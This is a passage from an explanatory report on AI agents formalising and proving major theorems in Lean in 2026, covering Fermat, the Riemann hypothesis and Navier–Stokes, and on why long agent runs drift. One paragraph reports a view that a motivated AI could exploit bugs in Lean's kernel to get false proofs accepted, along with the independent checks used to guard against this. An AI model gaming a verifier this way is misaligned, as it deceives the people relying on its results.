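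Anthropic hasn't disclosed the cost. It says the agents produced about six billion tokens with an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that this output would cost $300,000 at that model's list price. The estimate leaves out the text the agents read and apparently the failed attempts, but it also uses list prices, which are higher than Anthropic's own costs. Smaller projects can be much cheaper. Anthropic researchers formalised Vinogradov's theorem, that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes, in three days with three personal Claude subscriptions.

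### What Lean checked

Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, so one agent warned the team not to call the whole proof finished. Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. This build also ruled out circular reasoning, in which two theorems each depend on the other. Two independent tools later confirmed the proof.

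The intermediate results are often narrower than their names suggest. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the original papers. Darmon and colleagues define a modular curve by several equivalent geometric properties. The Lean version instead requires certain numbers computed from the curve to match the coefficients of a suitable function. Asher found no theorem in the code connecting the two definitions.

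This doesn't weaken the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers. A bad definition of "modular" could have stopped the agents from completing the proof, but it couldn't have made them prove the wrong theorem. In the chessboard example, by contrast, the faulty definition is part of the theorem's statement.

The code is correct but untidy. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude found that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. It found one basic lemma in more than 300 files. The shared graph prevented much duplication between the main theorems, but not between the half a million helper lemmas inside their proofs. The code is also fragile. After a Lean upgrade, 19 per cent of the proof files needed individual repairs.

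### Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard compiled the code himself and confirmed that it passes the standard check. In his blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026), he writes that the result tells mathematicians "essentially nothing" new. He was already 99.9 per cent sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and as far as he can tell the Lean version follows the early literature faithfully. It also uses earlier human formalisations. The new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and the smaller exponents come from a project others had already completed.

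He is much more enthusiastic about what the run shows the technique can do. If agents can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, he expects them to check new research as it appears. They could also expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never properly written down. He is particularly interested in the Langlands program, a large area of number theory whose literature he doesn't entirely trust.

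Buzzard's project continues because it has other aims. He promised to add basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide for exploring the modern proof, which takes a different route from Claude's. The Next Web reports that Mathlib doesn't accept AI reviews and that its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code, so the 13 million lines can't simply go into the library.

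### What a known proof makes easier

The Fermat run is strong evidence that agents can carry out technical work for days when they have a good shared record. Once Lean accepts a theorem, later agents can use it without reading its proof. The theorem's statement stays the same across sessions, so it doesn't gradually lose conditions the way rewritten notes can. The run also built much of the advanced number theory that Mathlib lacked, the kind of work on which LeanMarathon had stalled. But it used a different model and far more computing power than LeanMarathon, so the improvement can't be credited to Prove2Me alone.

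The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is weaker evidence of research judgement, because the agents knew that a proof existed. About 97 per cent of the theorems they proved on Prove2Me supported the final theorem. In the longest Danus project, where nobody had supplied a proof, about 21 per cent did. Neither percentage counts failed attempts, but the difference suggests that an existing proof helps agents a lot in choosing useful lemmas.

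Persistence is also a better strategy when a proof is already known. If an agent gets stuck on a lemma from Wiles's argument, it has good reason to correct the statement or look for another way to prove it. Wiles did not know whether Flach's method would work when he chose it, and the system in the Grothendieck run kept looking for a way around its obstacle without knowing whether one existed.

The agents exercised some judgement. They chose which lemmas to attempt, dropped routes that weren't working and replaced hard statements with easier ones that served the same purpose. LeanMarathon's Refiner even repaired a faulty published argument. But people had fixed the target in advance, and neither system had to decide whether it was true or worth pursuing. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they had to find the argument as well as write it in Lean.

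## The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line. After the August run on the zeta function, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a complete proof that he and Claude had found in about six weeks.

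If each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, we could calculate the expected number of primes up to n. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the actual number never differs from this by much more than √n (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of about 129, while √n is 1,000. The generalised hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude also proved, implies similar limits for primes in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7.

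OpenAI had released a partial result in October. Its model proved that every relevant zero lies within 3/8 of the critical line, improving on the known bound of 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through that proof.

### The toy setting

Alpöge released a four-page note with the code. The note includes a rough timeline of twenty steps, which Claude compiled afterwards. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the note, and *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026) translates the whole timeline into Chinese.

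Alpöge says the proof grew out of two ideas in a "toy setting", which appears to be a counterpart of the hypothesis for finite number systems that mathematicians proved decades ago. For example, in arithmetic modulo 7, where only the remainder after division by 7 matters, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions. The counterpart guarantees that the number of solutions to an equation of this type differs from 7 by at most 2√7, or about 5.3. The Riemann hypothesis similarly limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to about √x.

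One of the ideas comes from the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who used multiplicity to prove an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. The polynomial (x − 2)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at x = 2, because the polynomial and its first two derivatives equal zero there. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity. Constructing one that has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution of an equation therefore proves that the equation has at most 100 solutions.

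The other idea is a new and very short argument about signs. It starts from an identity that the timeline gives as

qN = Mᵏ + R.

Here q is the size of the number system, M is the sum to be bounded, N is a weighted count of the solutions to an equation in k unknowns, and R is the remainder. Suppose q = 3, k = 2, every weight is 1 and the equation is x₁x₂ = 0. Then M = 3 and N = 5, so the identity qN = Mᵏ + R becomes 15 = 9 + 6. In the cases that matter, qN and Mᵏ have opposite signs. R must then be at least as large as Mᵏ in absolute value, because adding it to Mᵏ changes the sign. Any bound on R therefore also gives a bound on M.

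Neither idea carries over directly to the whole numbers. Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and a number such as 8 has no derivative. Alpöge compares the difficulty to differentiating whole numbers.

### From 6 October to 16 November

| Date | Main steps in the timeline |
|---|---|
| 6 October | the Stepanov determinant, and first ideas for a version over the whole numbers |
| 8–14 October | weaker inequalities, and plans for determinants that would give stronger ones |
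| 19 October | the sign identity, and a search for its counterpart over the whole numbers |
| 20 October | a definite switch to a different sum over the primes |
| 15 November | the chain of theta lifts, its cost and the related estimates |
| 16 November | the generalised Riemann hypothesis |

The project seems to have started from a competitor's work. Mowshowitz says the first step was an OpenAI announcement. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers that day. Alpöge recalls recognising one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

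On 20 October, Alpöge and Claude changed what they were trying to bound, replacing the Möbius function with the von Mangoldt function Λ. The Möbius function is 0 for any number divisible by the square of a prime. For other numbers, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. Λ is log p for every power of a prime p and 0 for all other numbers. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis with either function, but a classical formula of Guinand and Weil connects Λ with the zeros. According to the timeline, this formula already had the definite sign they wanted.

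Their new target was

G(X) = Σ Λ(n)(X/n − 1) − X log X + (1 + γ)X,

where the sum runs over whole numbers n up to X, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. For X = 10, the sum is 9.11 and the other terms reduce it by 7.25, leaving 1.86. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), gives the range that the hypothesis allows. G(X) must stay within about 0.046√X of log 2π, which is 1.84. At X = 10 it may differ by 0.15, and it differs by only 0.02.

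The proof needs only an upper bound on G(X). A zero to the right of the critical line would make G(X) swing up and down by much more than √X as X grows, so a low enough upper bound rules out such a zero. The nontrivial zeros are symmetrical about the line, so none can lie to the left either.

### A chain of about √X theta lifts

Alpöge and Claude still needed a substitute for multiplicity. They found it in theta lifts, which work on highly symmetrical functions called automorphic forms. The modular functions in Wiles's proof are among the simplest automorphic forms. A theta lift converts a form for one group of symmetries into a form for another. Alpöge and Claude use each new form as the starting point for the next lift, and each lift adds to the multiplicity.

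Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum of length X, so a sum over the first million numbers would need about a thousand lifts in a row. Alpöge singles this out as the line that would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", though he also asks what else the length could have been. Enrico Bombieri's version of Stepanov's method provides a precedent in the toy setting, using a multiplicity of about √q.

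A longer chain also produces larger errors. One step dated 15 November calculated the exact loss from each lift and indicated that the argument would stop at 2/3, apparently short of the critical line at 1/2. Another step from the same day took an extra average over a family of related functions, and the finished proof reaches 1/2.

*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) summarizes how the parts of the proof fit together. The proof builds a single determinant from the chain of lifts and bounds it from above and below. The main terms of the two bounds cancel, leaving the upper bound on the sum over primes.

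Eleven of the twenty steps in the timeline date from October, and the other nine from 15 and 16 November. No step is dated in the 25 days between, although the timeline marks two October steps as continuing. Claude may have spent those weeks on failed attempts, or the dates may record when each step was finished rather than when it began. If the chain of lifts first appeared on 15 November, Claude worked out and formalised the hardest part of the proof in less than five days. But the chain may have been developing since October, in which case the project looks much more like a steady accumulation of results.

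### Who supplied which step

Alpöge takes credit for directing the project. He had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He chose the two ideas to combine and led the search for a setting over the whole numbers that resembled the toy one. He credits Claude with the length of the chain and most of the technical work on the larger symmetry groups, which he doesn't know well, and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" in the passage Mowshowitz quotes.

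In terms of Li and colleagues' research cycle, Alpöge mostly supplied the judgement and Claude the execution. The √X suggestion fits neither label neatly, since it came from Claude but determined the plan for everything after it. Claude could suggest it only because Alpöge had already set up the problem so that the length of a chain was the right question.

This division of credit is Alpöge's own, and he warns that parts of it are unreliable. Where Claude knew the mathematics better than he did, he was paraphrasing a summary Claude wrote, and he admits that his paraphrase may not make sense. An expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take the announcement seriously.

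The note gives no figures for tokens, cost, sessions or the number of agents. It doesn't describe the harness or how Claude kept records, and it mentions few failures apart from the obstacle at 2/3. Alpöge had an account of the confusion along the way, but a mathematician he trusted advised him to get to the point and give a timeline. The longer account would probably have been more useful to anyone studying long projects.

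According to 听雨, Alpöge has usually worked on other problems by picking a direction, giving a group of internal Claude agents a large token budget to explore it, and using another language model to turn their output into mathematics that his colleagues can read. He then sends promising results to experts and continues from their comments. If he worked this way here, he was carrying information from one group of agents to the next. People who worked with him say he also slept very little. Someone this closely involved can notice when an agent has forgotten something, so the project doesn't show whether Claude's own notes would have been enough for six weeks of work without him.

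### Checking the proof

Alpöge released no readable proof, so mathematicians had to rely entirely on Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
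3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks rule out mistakes that could make the chessboard theorem true for the wrong reason. Claude could have used odd definitions inside the proof, but it didn't write the theorem's statement.

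The fourth check is a precaution against faults in Lean itself. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean's kernel, the part that finally accepts or rejects a proof, have previously allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. Two of the checkers used here come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided the usual set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so nothing hidden in the source files could have interfered with them.

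Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He compiled all 175,187 files and found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which they depend and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran the same kernel on the full proof in under 28 minutes. Nick Katz took two months to go through Wiles's manuscript line by line, but his reading gave him an understanding of the argument, which a kernel check does not provide.

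A human-written proof posted on the same day shows how much harder it is to check ordinary prose. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that Brian Conrad had been reading for months. About eight hours after the draft appeared online, several readers had reported problems that AI models had helped them find.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

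Rubinstein reports that Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff worked with Claude to shorten the Lean proof, and on 25 November published a new version that proves the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 files, whereas the proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files five days earlier. Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition on 26 November, and all six kernels accepted it.

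The compact edition has less than half a per cent as many lines as the original. Some of the reduction may come from putting more on each line, but an edition written for readability has only 300,000 lines, less than a fiftieth as many as the original. The first proof was therefore correct but far longer than necessary. Lean could not detect this because it checks whether each step is valid, not whether it is necessary.

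Nobody has explained where the extra lines came from. Repetition is a likely cause, since it was common in the Fermat formalisation. Line count is a poor measure of how difficult a theorem is or how much an agent has achieved. Anyone judging the project by its mid-November output would have overestimated the necessary work by a factor of fifty or more.

The length also affects what other agents can do with the proof. If a line averages ten tokens, 17 million lines would fill a million-token context window 170 times, whereas 76,000 lines would fit in one. An agent could read the whole shorter version before trying to extend it, without relying on summaries.

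Shortening a proof is easier than finding one. Sernau's group started with an argument they knew was correct, and could use Lean to check that each change hadn't broken it. This is a good use of agents after a discovery, when a mistake does little harm. Alpöge also seems to have been right to finish the proof first, since in October he might have spent time tidying ideas that he and Claude later dropped.

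The formal proof is short, but readers still need an explanation of it. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the case of the ordinary zeta function. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but does not prove any of them outright. Alpöge had also asked Claude to write out the argument in prose and, as a joke, let the text run to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem was that a real number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

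On 29 November, nine days after the release, Axiom Math nevertheless extended the chain of lifts to the zeta functions of totally real fields, a large class of number systems. Its Lean proof takes three published theorems as given, so it is not complete in the way that Alpöge and Claude's is.

### Navier–Stokes: a year of work and a single prompt

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. According to De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math* (2026), OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September. The proof shows that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

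The idea of using the force came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years. Tao (2026) explains that their approach builds a flow by adding small, rapidly varying ripples one after another. The existing flow amplifies each new ripple until the ripple dominates.

About a year before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster began working on this approach with Alpöge, using language models. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* gives Buckmaster's account of what followed. Progress was slow until 15 August, when he and Alpöge proved a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Lean confirmed the proof, but the models' written version was barely readable, so the two started rewriting it. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI then heard about the work, and that its researchers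 turned to the force and finished the Navier–Stokes case over a weekend with a single prompt.

Buckmaster says OpenAI already had a team working on the problem, and he doesn't know how it reconstructed the approach so quickly. He says OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told him that the model had no access to his private Codex prompts, but would not say whether it had been trained on user data. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the magazine. The two sides also disagreed about authorship. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper that would acknowledge its model, and that Bubeck wanted to leave Alpöge out.

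This dispute affects what the result shows about long projects. If Buckmaster is right, the prompt may have contained the most valuable conclusion from a year of work, to concentrate on the force. That would be an important hint in Gowers's sense, because it rules out most approaches a model might otherwise try. If OpenAI's team reached the same conclusion on its own, the model did more of the work, but it still relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In either case, the single prompt is the last stage of a longer effort. The number of agents and the amount of computation are unclear.

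OpenAI's written argument is also less certain than its Lean proof. According to Torres's summary of their paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two do not correspond. A valid Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that a different written proof is correct.

Some specialists considered the outside force a loophole, since they usually study the equations without one. Alpöge and Buckmaster kept working on the harder, unforced version. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they and Matei Coiculescu had a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations, with a Lean version. Alpöge and Buckmaster also released an argument for unforced Navier–Stokes, which Torres describes as readable but incomplete. By then their work on fluids had lasted more than a year,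 much longer than the Riemann project, and had produced several connected results instead of one.

### Unique Games, Yang–Mills and VP ≠ VNP

Much less is known about how OpenAI obtained its other major results. On 6 October it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new. This suggests that the model did more than assemble known arguments.

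Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report that most of the 377 results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. It is unclear whether the Unique Games proof was one of them, or how long the model worked on it. Even a single prompt can start many subagents, as it did for the cycle double cover conjecture, and a harness could keep them working for days without another human message.

On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium Prize Problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), found that OpenAI had not properly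 credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. As with Navier–Stokes, the time the model took is a poor measure of how long the whole argument took to develop.

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent of a table of numbers, which is calculated like the determinant but without the minus signs. For a table with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large table, but by the theorem, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

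Computer scientists had seen this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s (Herbst, *167 Years, Then a Week*, 2026). Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released one later the same day. Both companies provided Lean versions, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The timing suggests that more than one model could solve the problem, but it doesn't show how long either run took or whether the two proofs were independent. The Navier–Stokes dispute shows how much a model might gain from even a rumour about which approach works.

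### How much an agent sustained alone

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens the objection that companies try long lists of problems and announce only the successes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that people had named this problem in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters still did not expect a proof until around 2035.

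Naming the problem in advance doesn't show how many attempts came before the successful one. Claude had failed twice in the sessions that Jarred Sumner started in July and August, and other people may have tried too. A fair success rate would include all of these attempts.

The Riemann project is still good evidence that an AI can contribute to a major theorem through weeks of work in which each step depends on earlier ones. Claude could propose the length of the chain only after the search for multiplicity had led to theta lifts, and could calculate the cost of each lift only after there was a chain. These steps had to be taken in order, even with more parallel computation. But Alpöge steered the work throughout, and Quanta Magazine notes that the result seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent AI results. The much less famous Grothendieck run is better evidence about an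 agent's own persistence, because Li and colleagues published the number of sessions and directives and the facts the system lost.

The names on the papers don't show who did what. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI now signs its mathematical results only with the company's name, on the grounds that they come "from everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Hexagon, the preprint server on which Axiom Math published its extension, requires contributors to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand. These disclosures are useful for assigning responsibility for a proof, but to judge how long an agent worked without help, readers would also need the prompts, the abandoned approaches and a record of when people intervened.

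## Why long runs lose their way

The six-week Riemann project ended in a proof, but Alpöge followed it closely enough to correct anything Claude forgot. In better-documented runs, agents lost warnings, mistook special cases for general progress and kept returning to approaches that had failed. Li and colleagues blame the way models learn mathematics. Other plausible causes are that rewriting the notes gradually removes facts, that errors accepted by a verifier spread, or that the models were too weak. These causes can act together, but each needs a different remedy.

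### Finished proofs without the failed attempts

Published papers contain theorems and proofs but seldom describe the months of failed attempts. Li and colleagues suggest that training data therefore includes many examples of how to carry out a step and few of how to choose one. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, adds to the imbalance. A program can quickly score an answer or a Lean proof, but the benefit of dropping an approach may not appear for weeks, and by then it is hard to tell which decision to reward.

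The hypothesis also applies to the notes an agent keeps. Choosing what to keep means predicting what the project will need later, and a model gets little practice at that from finished papers. Results are also more likely than doubts to appear in papers. If a model's summaries start to read like papers, each rewrite will tend to keep the main number and drop the warning attached to it.

The seventh variation in the Grothendieck run fits this explanation best, because the system had accurate notes on its six failures but still didn't recognize that it was time to combine them.

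The same weakness seems to appear outside mathematics. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

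None of this shows that the training texts are the cause. Good research decisions are also hard to reward, so a model that had read every abandoned draft might still choose badly. If missing records are the cause, further training on complete project logs, including dead ends, should improve a model's choice of the next step more than its ability to prove lemmas. If both abilities improved equally, or the choices got no better, missing records would be a poor explanation. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of training but didn't test it.

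### What survives repeated rewriting

The second explanation is that changes can accumulate whenever a process copies a text from its last copy instead of the original. This can happen without any bias towards finished papers.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this by having language models translate short English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. They used 150 texts each from collections of book summaries, film scripts and news articles. A stronger model split each new English version into separate claims and checked what share the original supported.

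The damage depended heavily on the intermediate language. When the model Llama translated news articles, accuracy fell roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. In chains that mixed several languages and models, the original text supported only 5 to 8 per cent of the claims after ten rounds, and 4 per cent after a hundred.

One article reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version produced by ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, a bus was fined $50,000. After a hundred rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 stayed in the text throughout, but its meaning changed twice. This is only one example, but it resembles the Grothendieck run, where a score remained after the warning that it was safe only for exploration had been lost.

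Another test more closely resembles maintaining research notes. When the models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles in English, with instructions to preserve the full meaning, accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. In separate translation tests, stricter instructions reduced the loss of accuracy, as did a very low temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words less random. At that setting, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable.

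The experiment shows that rewriting alone can distort facts, but it is weak evidence of how fast current models lose them. It used small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and Mohamed and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. The accuracy score also measures distortion better than omission, because if a caveat disappears and everything else stays correct, the original text still supports every remaining claim.

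Suppose a caveat has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each of the Grothendieck system's roughly 200 rewritings. Then

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

so the caveat would have about a 13 per cent chance of lasting the whole run.

This assumes that the rewritings are independent, with the same chance of survival each time. In practice some caveats are more prominent than others. If half of them always survive and the other half survive each rewriting with probability 0.98, the average for the first rewriting is still 0.99. But after 200 rewritings the surviving share is

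0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51.

The mixed translation chains also lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off. If the rate of loss had stayed constant, almost no accuracy would have been left after 100 rounds.

Rereading the original record changes the result much more. If the harness compares the summary with the archive after every ten rewritings and restores whatever is missing, the chance that the caveat is present never falls below 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Even if each comparison catches a missing caveat only half the time, the chance just before a comparison settles at about 83 per cent. The archive in the Grothendieck run was far too large to reread in full, but a harness could store each warning with the program it concerns and check only the warnings for programs in use.

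The warning was lost well before the 200th rewriting. If the rewritings were spread evenly over the 240 sessions, about 33 of them fell between the warning in session 4 and the false record in session 44. With a 99 per cent chance of surviving each rewriting, the warning would have had a 72 per cent chance of surviving them all. So the loss is unsurprising if many facts were at risk, and people noticed this one because of the trouble it caused. The real survival rate may also have been lower.

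If rewriting is the main cause, agents with complete and accurate notes should make good decisions. RMA's ablations support this over six rounds, since agents did much better with the full store than with shortened versions of it. The seventh variation is evidence against it, because the agent tried it despite having accurate notes on the six failures.

### How far an accepted error can spread

A false statement does more harm in a long project than in a short one because more work comes to depend on it. The final theorem in the longest Danus project rests on 664 facts that a model had checked. If one in every hundred accepted facts were false, independently of the others, the chance that all 664 were true would be

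0.99⁶⁶⁴ ≈ 0.001.

For a 90 per cent chance that all of them are true, no more than about one in 6,300 could be false. A real project may tolerate a higher error rate, since a false lemma is sometimes easy to repair and some facts have more than one proof. But it may also need a lower one, because a verifier that misses one kind of mistake will probably miss it repeatedly.

In the first attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost track of the project even though they were writing Lean. This is a counterexample to this explanation, which implies that exact checking should keep runs on course. A better verifier also could not have prevented the fourteen sessions of special cases in the Grothendieck run, because the mistake was about the status of the results, not their proofs.

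Accepted errors explain well why a finished argument turns out to be false, but they explain much less about why a run repeats itself or stops making progress.

### Whether the models were too weak

The last and simplest explanation is that the models were not yet capable enough. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, and newer ones have already made some supports unnecessary. A simple loop solved all nine of the Erdős problems for which AlphaProof Nexus had used an elaborate design, and the successor to Danus dropped several of Danus's components. If this continues, careful records and frequent steering may also become unnecessary.

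METR's measurements are the main evidence that agents are managing longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, and their times measure how long each task is. METR then fits a curve to each model's results to find its 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do. Newsroom America puts the horizon's doubling time at four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year.

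METR's data also bear on how accuracy changes over many dependent steps. In a simple model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in each hour of work. An agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks would then succeed a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks, and luck would largely determine whether it succeeded on any one task.

The results for GPT-5 don't fit this picture. Its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt had an even chance, all six would agree on only

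2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3 per cent

of tasks, but GPT-5's attempts agreed on about two-thirds. Most of its failures therefore came from something about the particular task, such as a method it didn't know or a trap it fell into every time. That favours missing ability over accumulated bad luck, at least for tasks of a few hours. It also suggests that restarting a failed run with the same model will often lead to the same failure.

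The exact horizons are less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

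If model weakness fully explains these failures, a stronger model should overcome them with the same notes and harness, and elaborate harnesses should lose their advantage. They have not lost it yet. In First Proof's third batch, ProofCouncil solved nine problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Astra also needed the Pharos harness to find its new proof of Hartshorne's conjecture. Better models are also still unreliable at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

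Older models have proved some results that seemed to need a stronger one. After OpenAI announced that Astra had constructed a non-sofic group, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable proved in ordinary chat sessions that such groups exist, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The announcement helped, because people then knew which problem to try and which answer to expect. Even so, the older models evidently had much of the necessary ability before anyone used it.

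A stronger model also can't fully make up for a warning that is missing from its notes. It might test an unexplained record instead of relying on it, but it would have to spend effort rediscovering something that had already been learned earlier in the project.

### From software tasks to mathematics

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. These features make them closer to set problems than to research.

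METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A mathematician who returns to an old approach also needs to remember what has been tried.

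METR's task set contains few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228. By May, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) had already presented evidence in April that AI can complete some coding tasks that would take people weeks.

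GPT-5.4 Pro has already solved a problem that a mathematician expected to take an expert one to three months. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, or roughly five doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, extending the curve to mathematics would wrongly put such problems another 20 months away. Human time seems to be a poor common scale for mathematics and the work the curve measures.

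Daniel Litt doubts that the time people take to solve a problem is a good measure of its difficulty, even within mathematics. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, he points out that top students have about an hour and a half for an Olympiad problem, while many professional mathematicians would take longer. The time depends on practice and motivation as well as on difficulty.

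Results from software tasks transfer best to formalisation, because Lean checks each attempt much as a test suite checks a program. METR's trend makes the eleven-day Fermat run less surprising, but it is a much poorer guide to how an agent will behave when nothing it has tried works and no program can check its progress.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

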